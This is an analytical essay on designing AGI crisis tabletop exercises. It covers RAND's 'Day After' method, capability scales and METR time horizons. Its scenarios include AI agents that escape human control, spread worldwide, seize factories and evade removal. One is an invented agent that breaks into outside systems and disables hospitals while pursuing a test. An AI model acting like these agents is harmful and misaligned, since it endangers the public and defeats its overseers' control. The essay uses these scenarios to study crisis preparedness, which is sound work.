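# Designing AGI Crisis Exercises: Scenarios at Different Levels of AI Capability

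## What an AGI crisis exercise is

An AGI crisis exercise is a meeting where people work through a fictional emergency caused by advanced artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about the definition and therefore about whether any existing system qualifies. Research institutes, governments and AI companies hold these exercises to learn what they would want to know and have ready before a real emergency. They are usually tabletop exercises, in which people sit in a room and talk through their response while a facilitator leads the discussion. People in the field also call the exercises "games" and the participants "players".

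RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, has published the fullest accounts of how these exercises run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions built on one fictional crisis, Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. An expert tells them that a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. After the players question the expert, the facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, leads them through their objectives and several courses of action, the response options drawn up by their fictional staffs. They then agree on advice to the president. The scenario moves forward a week,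 and the players learn in a second briefing that the attack came from AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The players advise the president again and review their first recommendations.

A scenario is the written situation, which covers the AI, its effects, the crisis and the setting. A turn is one round of briefing and discussion, and a run is one playing of a scenario by one group. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report. It sets out the questions the players' advice depended on, the response capabilities they wished for (things a government can do in a crisis, such as tracing an attack quickly) and the playbooks they found missing. A playbook is a plan for a type of crisis, written before it happens.

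Many war games also need adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves, such as whether a blockade holds or an ally sends ships. An umpire, a rulebook or a computer model can do this. RAND's AGI exercises need very little adjudication because the design team writes both turns in advance. The agents spread through the world's networks regardless of what the group recommended a week earlier. The players therefore never see their own choices tested, but the researchers can compare runs because every group faced the same two briefings.

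### Exploring a problem and rehearsing a plan

A fire drill checks whether people can carry out a plan that is assumed to be good, while a brainstorming session about a fire is for people who don't have a plan yet. Military analysts often call the first kind of activity an exercise and the second a wargame. *How Wargames Impact Warplans*, a one-page guide from the American defence research organisation CNA, distinguishes wargames, which "discover questions" for analysts to study, from exercises, which "perfect the actions" that a war plan calls for. By that usage, nearly everything called an AGI exercise is a wargame.

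Organisers use these exercises to explore because there is hardly any plan to rehearse. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. The players first reviewed the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, meaning that an AI system there might be acting outside human direction with no ready way to stop it. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, then a hint that China might have reached AGI. Some players represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign powers, including China. Unlike RAND's committee of American officials, the group therefore included an adversary. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one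 player, Peter Huang, as saying "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency. This is one attendee's impression in the host's own short account, so it is poor evidence of what plans governments have, but it does explain why the organisers were exploring.

An exploratory exercise has no correct answer, so players can't fail it as they could a drill, and its results have to be read differently. It produces a list of questions the players raised and things they wanted. If players recommend shutting down a network, the after-action report is evidence that informed people, given that briefing, thought a shutdown was desirable. Engineers would have to determine whether a shutdown would work.

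### Where the "Day After" method came from

RAND calls its AGI series "Day After" exercises, after a method it developed at the end of the Cold War to study nuclear proliferation. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how the people who support US defence policy in Washington would think about a world with more nuclear powers. The US Air Force funded the work. The team considered and rejected several other methods. A literature review would have captured only the views of the minority who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the team had no way to draw a random sample and the answers would have depended on the wording. Two-sided games, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, would have tested people's views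 harder. But the games might have developed differently, making the groups difficult to compare, and the researchers would have been too busy running the games to observe them.

Instead, they chose something closer to a business-school case study. Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a decision memo at every step. They started on "the Day Of", when the president faced a critical change in the nuclear status quo. They then moved to "the Day After", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the Day Before" and asked what policies adopted at that point would make the whole sequence less likely or less damaging. The team wrote four scenarios, set in the collapsing Soviet Union, the greater Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people played at least one of them. The players included Air Force staff, congressional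 aides, diplomats, intelligence officers, think-tank analysts and five journalists.

Millot and colleagues chose their players deliberately and claimed no statistical relevance for their findings. They did believe they had found the main schools of thought that would dominate the Washington debate in the near future. Their method is well suited to that claim because it is about opinion.

Two years later the Department of Defense asked RAND to apply the same method to a much less familiar subject, attacks through computer networks on the systems that run a country's power, money and air traffic. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe a field that was changing fast and had not yet been precisely defined. Their scenario was a conflict around the year 2000 between Iran and the United States with its allies, centred on a threat to Saudi Arabia. They ran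 it six times between January and June 1995, refining it as they went, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information-systems industries. They thought the method was particularly well suited to such a new and technical subject, because policymakers needed a basic education in it before they could say anything useful, and an exercise provided that quickly.

Molander and colleagues also noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as more serious during the session, as the researchers themselves had during their own work. Perhaps both groups were learning about the problem, or perhaps spending two hours or two months inside an alarming story would have this effect on anyone. With only six runs and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the AGI exercises, whose players also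 learn about the subject from the people who wrote the scenario.

David Mussington later set out the method in a chapter of the RAND volume *New challenges, new tools for defense decisionmaking* (Johnson, Libicki and Treverton, 2003). Smith and colleagues say that the AGI series drew inspiration from the method, and refer readers to that chapter for a fuller discussion. They kept the council of advisers, the prepared crisis and the worsening second step, but loosened the third step. In the 1993 exercises, everyone considered what could have been done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. In the AGI series, players always look back at their first decisions, but only some groups go on to discuss that question.

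### The case for using it on AGI

AGI could have very large effects on economies and military power, but nobody can predict them in detail. Smith and colleagues conclude that the US government will probably make policy on these effects mainly in response to crises and particular incidents, rather than in advance. They take this from a 2025 paper by Joel Predd, a RAND researcher and one of their co-authors, which called for contingency plans for AGI. The argument for gaming AGI crises is that a government that cannot legislate for an unknown technology can still prepare for emergencies, by working out which facts it would need quickly and which tools and plans it lacks.

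The argument for preparing with games comes from Edward Parson's 1996 essay "What Can You Learn from a Game?", which Smith and colleagues also draw on. An analyst who knows which factors matter in a problem, and how they affect one another, can build a model and calculate. When the analyst doesn't know this, a game can help, because players who must reach a decision have to say what it depends on. Suppose a group cannot choose between retaliating against China and asking for its help until someone establishes who launched the attack. The researchers then learn, without having assumed it, that attribution is one of the central factors. The same reasoning favours many short runs with varied groups over one long run with a select group, since someone from the Treasury may see a dependency that a cyber specialist would miss.

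The argument depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others. One is that there will be a "day after", meaning a recognisable event followed by enough time for a committee to meet. But AI might change a society gradually, with no single event that would prompt anyone to convene the principals, or events might move too fast for a meeting. The format doesn't fit either case well.

The prediction that policy will wait for a crisis is also a judgement about American politics, and readers could accept it too readily. If officials practise only the response, they may put less effort into prevention, where many players in the 1993 nuclear exercises thought it should go. The "Day Before" step guarded against this, and it seems a pity that the AGI exercises treat it as optional.

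The method also relies on players who think somewhat as real decision-makers would. Smith and colleagues count 50 players across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 played in a single run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts who know AI policy may ask better questions than a cabinet secretary would, but they are weaker evidence about what a cabinet secretary would do.

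Smith and colleagues' hardest assumption to defend is that running one scenario enough times will eventually let them judge which policies are best. The 1993 team, with 239 players, never claimed that much. More runs will show more reliably what people recommend, but the second briefing stays the same whatever the players do, so no recommendation ever succeeds or fails. Evidence of how well a policy works would have to come from outside the exercise.

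### Who runs them now

Rich Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs its AGI exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds and gives the intended players as policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and the team behind Intelligence Rising, a strategic role-playing game, have each built exercises in which the AI becomes more capable during play. Governments hold their own exercises and also send players to those run by others. RAND invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies to its Robot Insurgency exercise.

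AI companies plan for crises in private. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI incident, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relayed the report, the triggers they consider include a swarm of AI agents escaping from an internal test environment and a criminal finding a new use for a model already on the market. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and said it does not consider them inevitable.

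RAND asks its players how to end the crisis, whereas the companies' executives are reportedly asking mostly how the public and politicians will react to it. The executives do not expect new regulation to pass under present conditions, and they want to help shape any laws Washington considers after a disaster. Their prediction matches Predd's, but they have a commercial stake in what the crisis produces. This account rests on one news report, and the companies have published nothing like an after-action report to check it against.

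Designers of AGI exercises face uncertainty about the technology itself, a difficulty their predecessors largely escaped. Everybody playing the 1993 scenarios knew what a nuclear bomb does, and the uncertainty was about who would have one and what the United States would do about it. The technology in the 1995 cyber exercises was less well understood, but the networks existed and engineers could examine them. RAND sets its AGI crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the rest of the world is much as it is today, so the AI is the main thing the designers must invent. Smith and colleagues write scenarios at several capability levels, defined by how much the AI can do, how reliably and how independently. An agent that can break into a power company but loses track of its task after an afternoon creates a different crisis from one that can keep working for months while evading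 removal. Nobody knows which level will arrive, or when, but the designer has to pick one before anybody can write the first briefing.

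## Specifying how capable the AI is

A designer could simply announce that the AI in the scenario is AGI, but the players would then imagine quite different machines. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team at Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, wants a machine that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a related test: give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,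 said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, as Scientific American reported in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

If an expert tells the players only that a company has built AGI, one player may treat this as old news while another starts planning for mass unemployment. Designers can avoid this confusion by describing the system itself. The description has at least six parts, and designers can change each one independently.

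### Six settings

Breadth is the range of tasks the AI can do. The agents in Robot Insurgency break into machines and then begin to take over factories. If they could only break in, the players would face a severe cyberattack, and the usual cyber agencies could lead the response. But running a factory requires scheduling production, ordering parts and dealing with breakdowns. Agents that can do all this might also pay people to help them, so the players have to think about banks and suppliers too.

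Performance is how well the AI does those tasks compared with people who are good at them. Defenders facing agents about as good as an ordinary professional hacker mostly struggle with the number of intrusions, since their own specialists can understand and undo each one. If the agents outperform every specialist, the players may have to rely on another AI to explain what the agents have done, and decide whether to trust that AI.

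A system can do brilliant work and still fail often, so reliability needs its own setting. If a job takes 20 steps in a row and failures are independent, an AI that succeeds 90% of the time at each step finishes the whole job about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Nobody would let an AI with a 12% success rate defend a water plant. An attacker who loses nothing by failing might accept that rate, because 20 independent attempts would give a better than 90% chance of at least one success. Low reliability therefore tends to favour the attacker, although failed attempts leave traces for investigators. If the designer raises reliability, the players gain the option of putting an AI in charge of the defence.

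How independently the AI acts affects whom the players are dealing with. When a person has to approve each step, there is somebody to arrest, deter or negotiate with. In Robot Insurgency, nobody directs the agents and the agents don't communicate, so the players had to guess at their goals. The damage in Los Angeles would have been the same whether China or a rogue agent was responsible, but Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted different responses. If China had launched the attack, they wanted an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt China in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China to cooperate quickly in locking down networks.

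The AI's speed and the number of copies determine how much can happen between one meeting and the next. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Engineers might still isolate one fast agent in one data centre, but containing thousands of copies in dozens of countries would require simultaneous action by governments and companies that may not trust each other. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. That setting may have contributed more to their pessimism than the agents' intelligence did. If the AI improves during play, designers also have to specify how much it speeds up AI research.

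Access means who can use the model or hold a copy of it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks at scale. If criminals can reach such a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can close their accounts. If they have their own copies, closing accounts won't stop them, and officials have to pursue the criminals or protect their targets. Players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, about an AI-generated virus, faced a similar choice between restricting AI models and concentrating on the people who might misuse them, which is hard to make sensibly without knowing who already has the models.

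### The Levels of AGI grid

Smith and colleagues refer readers to Morris and colleagues for ways to define AI capabilities. Their scheme covers breadth and performance, with a separate scale for independence. Morris and colleagues rate performance against adults who already have the relevant skill, so they would compare an AI's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Their two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are their judgements from September 2023, and general systems have advanced a great deal since then.

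| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Does not apply | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
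| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues have not specified what share of tasks counts as "most" or listed the tasks. They say that the chatbots Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind are at Level 1, that Shanahan's and Suleyman's definitions fit Level 2 best, and that OpenAI's fits Level 4. Two players who both say "AGI" could therefore mean systems three levels apart.

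The separate autonomy scale also has six levels. At Level 0 people work without AI, and at Level 1 they use it as a tool for small parts of a task they fully control. At Level 2 the AI is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when a person asks it to. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4 the AI drives the work while people guide it, and at Level 5 it acts with full autonomy. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes the higher autonomy levels possible but not necessary. For example, a company could build a superhuman system and use it only as a consultant.

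### Two fictional systems on the grid

RAND writes its scenarios at several capability levels, but Smith and colleagues do not assign a level to the agents in Robot Insurgency. RAND's summary of Viral Uplift does not give one either, nor does its summary of Two Moonshots, in which a company claims to have reached AGI. Readers have to infer the levels of these fictional systems from the story to place them on the grid.

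The scale of the attack in Robot Insurgency suggests at least Expert performance at cyberattacks. From the published description, the agents could be an Expert narrow system that only carries out cyberattacks, but if they can also run the factories they take, they might be a general system at Level 2 or higher. FlowGPT is easier to place because it is described as a "frontier model", which usually means one of the most advanced general-purpose systems. A designer could reasonably put it at Level 2 in the general column.

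If the designer puts the Robot Insurgency agents in the same cell as FlowGPT, the two systems still present officials with problems that have little in common. Officials facing FlowGPT might be able to end the crisis by calling the developer, but the players in Robot Insurgency have nobody to call, and the agents are already everywhere. Much of this difference comes from access, speed and the number of copies, which the grid leaves out. The grid covers reliability only indirectly, because an AI that often fails would presumably receive a lower performance rating.

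The autonomy scale separates the two systems but fits the Robot Insurgency agents badly. FlowGPT is a consultant if the criminals ask it for help with each attack, and it moves up the scale as they hand over more of the work. The Robot Insurgency agents look like Level 5, except that Morris and colleagues assume a Level 5 AI acts as people would want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Their scale describes autonomy that people have chosen to grant, so an AI that has escaped human control does not really belong on it.

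RAND may have good reasons for leaving capability levels out of the exercises themselves. On its page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND describes the centre's aim as common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements", and a two-hour exercise leaves no time to argue about percentiles. There seems to be less reason to omit the capability settings from the after-action reports. Without them, a reader who finds that players asked for different things in two scenarios cannot tell how much of the difference came from the AI and how much from the crisis.

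A profile of separate abilities might serve exercise designers better than a single level. *Levels of AGI* already allows for systems with uneven abilities, and warns that an AI with strong chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A later Google paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead treats progress as a rise in a single score, an AI's expected performance across all computable tasks. The score is hypothetical, since nobody can test an AI on every computable task, and it would be of little use to a national security adviser.

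### Time horizons as a measured scale

METR offers a number that people can actually measure. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times those who succeed. It then runs each AI on the same tasks six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

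p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon from the same curve. Designers should note that the horizon gets much shorter as the required reliability rises. If *b* is set to 1 for simplicity, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

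METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was still the newest model on its page at the start of September, at "at least 16 hours". It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit reflects a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer.

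Values below the limit are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) published notes on the original paper's limitations that give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) looked at errors in the human completion times and suggested that correcting them might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

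A designer can still use the number to keep a scenario within plausible bounds. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At those rates, a 16-hour horizon would grow to between about 50 and 360 hours over RAND's lead time of 12 to 18 months, or from a little over one working week to nine. The range is wide and the starting value is only a lower bound, but the estimate gives a designer reason to reject an AI that loses track of every software task after an afternoon, unless the scenario explains why progress stopped.

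The horizon is a poor guide to most of the other settings. An AI with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in two hours and then stop, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can operate alone, although people often read it that way. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January notes report horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A long software horizon may make the cyberattack in Robot Insurgency more believable, but it is little help in judging whether the agents could keep a factory running.

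A 50% horizon describes an AI's average success on tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks can differ widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an attacker's job is one that the model always fails, making 20 attempts with copies of the same model won't help. A designer who gives an AI agent many copies should therefore decide whether they all share the same weaknesses, since defenders could look for any that they share.

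Horizons of months or years are harder still to interpret, because most human projects of that length involve other people and METR's tasks do not. According to the January notes, the data don't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a whole job alone or could only replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager. The difference matters in a crisis exercise because people can stop an AI that needs their feedback by withholding it.

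### Stated and claimed capabilities

A designer can state all of these settings as fact. By the second briefing of Robot Insurgency, the players know that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They may privately doubt that AI could do this within 18 months, but their task is to accept it and work out a response.

Two Moonshots begins its second turn with a leading US company that has crossed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI and is asking for direct government support. The players have to judge the claim before they can evaluate the request, because the company may be right, may sincerely be using an undemanding definition, or may be exaggerating to get the money. This kind of exercise produces more evidence about how people weigh technical claims than about what they would do if they knew the AI was that capable.

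Governments may well face this problem outside an exercise. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that AI developers publish substantially different capability thresholds and that no one can reliably confirm whether a developer has crossed one. Even when independent testing is careful, people can still disagree about the results, as an invented case shows.

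Suppose the company in a scenario says its model scores 95% on a test of unfamiliar problems, while an independent laboratory gets only 60% from the same model on the same problems. The two may have used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work on a task. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before running its main tests. The laboratory in the scenario might instead have used one standard scaffold for every company's models, while the company used one it had built for its own.

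Both scores can be correct. The lower one is better for comparing the model with its rivals, while the higher one is better evidence of what the company can get the model to do on this kind of task. The outcome of a crisis might depend on the difference. If thieves stole the model without the company's scaffold, the lower score could be a better estimate of what they could do with it, at least until they built something similar. A committee couldn't use either score to judge whether the model could run a power station or keep working after its operators tried to stop it.

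A designer who wants players to weigh a claim like this has to decide privately whether it is true and how the company tested the model. Otherwise the expert giving the briefing will have to invent answers to players' questions, and different groups may hear different answers. The expert should also say whose claim it is. Players are likely to trust the expert, so "the company reports a score of 95%" could lead to a very different discussion from "the model can solve almost any new problem."

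## Turning a capability into a crisis in society

To turn a capability into an emergency, the designer has to decide who can use the AI, what those people or the AI itself do with the capability, what harm follows, and which institution must act. Suppose an AI is very good at finding flaws in software. If only its developer's staff can use it, they may spend their time fixing those flaws. If criminals can use it too, somebody might break into a water company. The players then need to know which systems the intruders reached, because the company's accounts department can deal with a breach of the billing records, but a problem with the pumps may need a public health agency within hours.

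At each step from capability to crisis, something might prevent the harm. The developer could notice a suspicious customer, an engineer could spot an odd change, or a hospital could switch to paper records. A designer who wants the harm to happen should decide why none of this prevented it, because players will ask.

### Missing links

In Robot Insurgency, the designers deliberately left the culprit out of the first briefing. Smith and colleagues' published summary also omits who made the agents, how they got loose and what they are after, even in the second briefing. The players asked for a way to find out who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, which Smith and colleagues list among the response capabilities the government might develop. This capability may well be worth having, but the players wanted it partly because the scenario left out that information.

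Sometimes an exercise's format determines which institution is responsible before anyone considers the question. Every group in Robot Insurgency played the same committee of senior officials, so the responsible institution was always the top of the US government. The players noticed that much of the power to act lay outside the government. They expected to depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour, and on manufacturers, some of them foreign, to shut down robots and vehicles.

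Designers also tend to jump from a strong capability to a national catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) criticizes strategic thinking about AI for concentrating on the extremes of human extinction and radical abundance, and describes four futures in between. In the mildest, most AI accidents hurt only the firm that caused them. In the worst, destructive incidents are frequent, spread between countries and cost far more than AI earns. In the two middle futures, accidents are more frequent or larger than in the mildest, and a single one could be serious enough for a cabinet to meet. An exercise built around one such accident would still miss how the costs add up over many. To show this, a designer could start the exercise on the day a large insurer refuses to cover AI accidents, or the day the third hospital in a month fails.

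### One hospital emergency, three kinds of AI

An invented example shows how much the middle of the chain matters. A network of nine American hospitals loses access to its patient records and drug-dispensing cabinets at 2 a.m. Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons postpone operations, and by noon two patients have died after delays in treatment. All three versions of the exercise start with this same harm, and only the AI's part in it changes.

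| | AI assists criminals | AI attacks under direction | AI acts without direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | A gang broke in after a commercial AI model helped it plan | A gang gave an AI agent the target, and the agent carried out the attack | An AI company's agent, stuck on a difficult test, searched outside computers for help and disabled the hospitals' systems on the way |
| Further harm to expect | More attacks, as fast as the gang's members can work | Attacks on dozens of other hospitals within days | Hard to predict, since the agent has no interest in hospitals |
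| Evidence available | A ransom note, and the developer's records of the gang's account | A ransom note, and logs of more actions than people could take. The gang runs its own copy of the model, so there is no account to trace | Similar logs at the hospitals, but no ransom note. The company has records of what the agent did and has not looked at them |
| Responsible body | The FBI, while the federal health department supports the hospitals | The FBI and the national cyber-defence agency, with the White House coordinating | No obvious one. The FBI takes the first call, but only the company can stop the agent |
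| Decision for the players | Whether to ask the developer to restrict the model's help with computer security for all its customers | Whether to disconnect hospitals that the agent has not yet reached | Whether to ask every leading AI company to suspend its agents and search its records |

The doctors' work on the first night is the same in all three cases, and some of the officials' work is too. Players in Robot Insurgency similarly identified "no-regret" measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, that they would take whoever was responsible. An exercise that stopped at these common responses would show almost no effect of AI capability.

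The scenarios differ in what the players have to give up. Restricting the commercial model would hinder the gang, but it would also deprive the hospitals' own security staff of a tool. Disconnecting unaffected hospitals would delay test results and may harm patients in places the agent would never have attacked. Suspending every company's agents to catch one would interrupt work at many firms, and officials may have no legal power to order it.

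In the undirected version, the players should not receive the whole column. They would see the hospitals' logs and learn that there is no ransom note, and some would probably suspect a foreign government. The facilitator needs the full story from the start, so that if a player proposes calling the AI companies, the facilitator can say what each company finds and how long it takes.

Comparisons between capability levels are fairer if every scenario opens with the same amount of harm, even though a more capable AI might be expected to do more damage. If the number of deaths rose with capability, players who asked for harsher measures might be reacting to the deaths rather than to the AI's capability. The comparison is still imperfect, because the harm that players expect next differs between levels.

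### Setting the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead

Hospitals in this example are the same as today's, as they would be in a RAND exercise, even though play is set 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith and colleagues tell players to assume that known weaknesses in computer systems are about as serious as they are now, and that American politics has much the same tone. Anything the scenario does not expressly change stays as it is.

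They chose the short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to see what a crisis might look like soon. The rule also has practical advantages. Players get no preparation and have only two hours, so every invented change to the world uses up some of that time. A former Treasury official can use what she knows about the real banking system instead of learning about a fictional one. And if the group concludes that hospitals need better backups, someone can start working on that the next morning.

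RAND did not follow the interval exactly in Robot Insurgency. The four runs began in spring 2025, and the published summary dates the attack to late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year later. The difference hardly matters to the players, but it matters to anyone who later checks the scenario against events.

The rule advances the AI by a year or more but leaves the rest of society unchanged. In reality, hospitals would repair some weaknesses during that time, security firms would build the new models into their products, and lawmakers might act. Unless the designers add these changes, players may conclude that defence is hopeless only because the scenario gave defenders no time to prepare.

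Assuming that society stands still can also make the crisis too mild. Companies and public bodies are handing more work to AI agents, and each handover creates something new that can fail. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five said it had a mature system for governing them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems with little slack, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Putting agents into old hospital or banking systems makes them faster and more complicated. If Jackson is right, the unadapted society in RAND's scenarios is realistic in one respect, since institutions often adopt a technology before they learn to manage it. But the scenarios also freeze the amount of AI in use, which may be less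 realistic.

One remedy is to relax the rule. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can trace the attack quickly, or the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players with better defences still think an effective response is impossible, the setting was probably not the only cause of the earlier pessimism.

### The objection that AI spreads slowly

Some researchers would question the chain itself, because it allows a new capability to change society within months. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that large economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish inventing a better AI method from making useful products, from adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product), and from diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption grows). Inventions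 can arrive suddenly, but people and organisations then have to change how they work, and do so carefully in dangerous fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Epic, a hospital software company that built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to doctors who had not yet noticed the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experiences like this, along with regulation, will keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical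 techniques.

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI spreading slowly outside dangerous fields too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, the gains from electric power had still not shown up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so faster progress in the laboratory does not directly bring them closer.

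The objection is strongest against scenarios in which the harm depends on wide adoption. Sudden mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise within a year or so, so the objection applies to RAND's economic games. It also applies to scenarios in which hospitals let an AI prescribe drugs without a doctor, or armies hand it their command systems. It partly applies to Robot Insurgency. Connected vehicles and drones already exist in large numbers, so an attack on them needs no new adoption. But AI agents can take over and run a factory only if it is already automated enough for software to control it.

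The objection that capabilities take time to affect society applies least to scenarios about misuse. A single group with access to a suitable model may be enough to cause a crisis, even if nobody else has found a use for it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers RAND's exercises about an AI-generated virus, proposes response capabilities that include monitoring how such AI spreads and better early warning of outbreaks. These make sense whether or not ordinary companies have adopted AI. The objection still has some force, since a person with a design for a virus would have to make it, and laboratory work involves delays and failures.

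Designers can reply that slow adoption might make an attack worse, because the regulations and procurement committees that delay a hospital's purchase of an AI defence system don't delay the gang attacking it. I don't think the figures on working hours rule this out, since they measure ordinary use and a few hundred criminals would barely change them.

 The harder question is how much damage those few hundred could do, and an exercise cannot settle that.

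Designers can also point out that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, while emergency planners have to think about less likely ones too. This justifies running the exercise, but not treating everything the players ask for as a priority, because priorities depend partly on how likely each crisis is. The two sides are closer on remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main defence against catastrophic risks, and the players in Robot Insurgency asked for backup systems. The disagreement would matter more if players recommended drastic restrictions on AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

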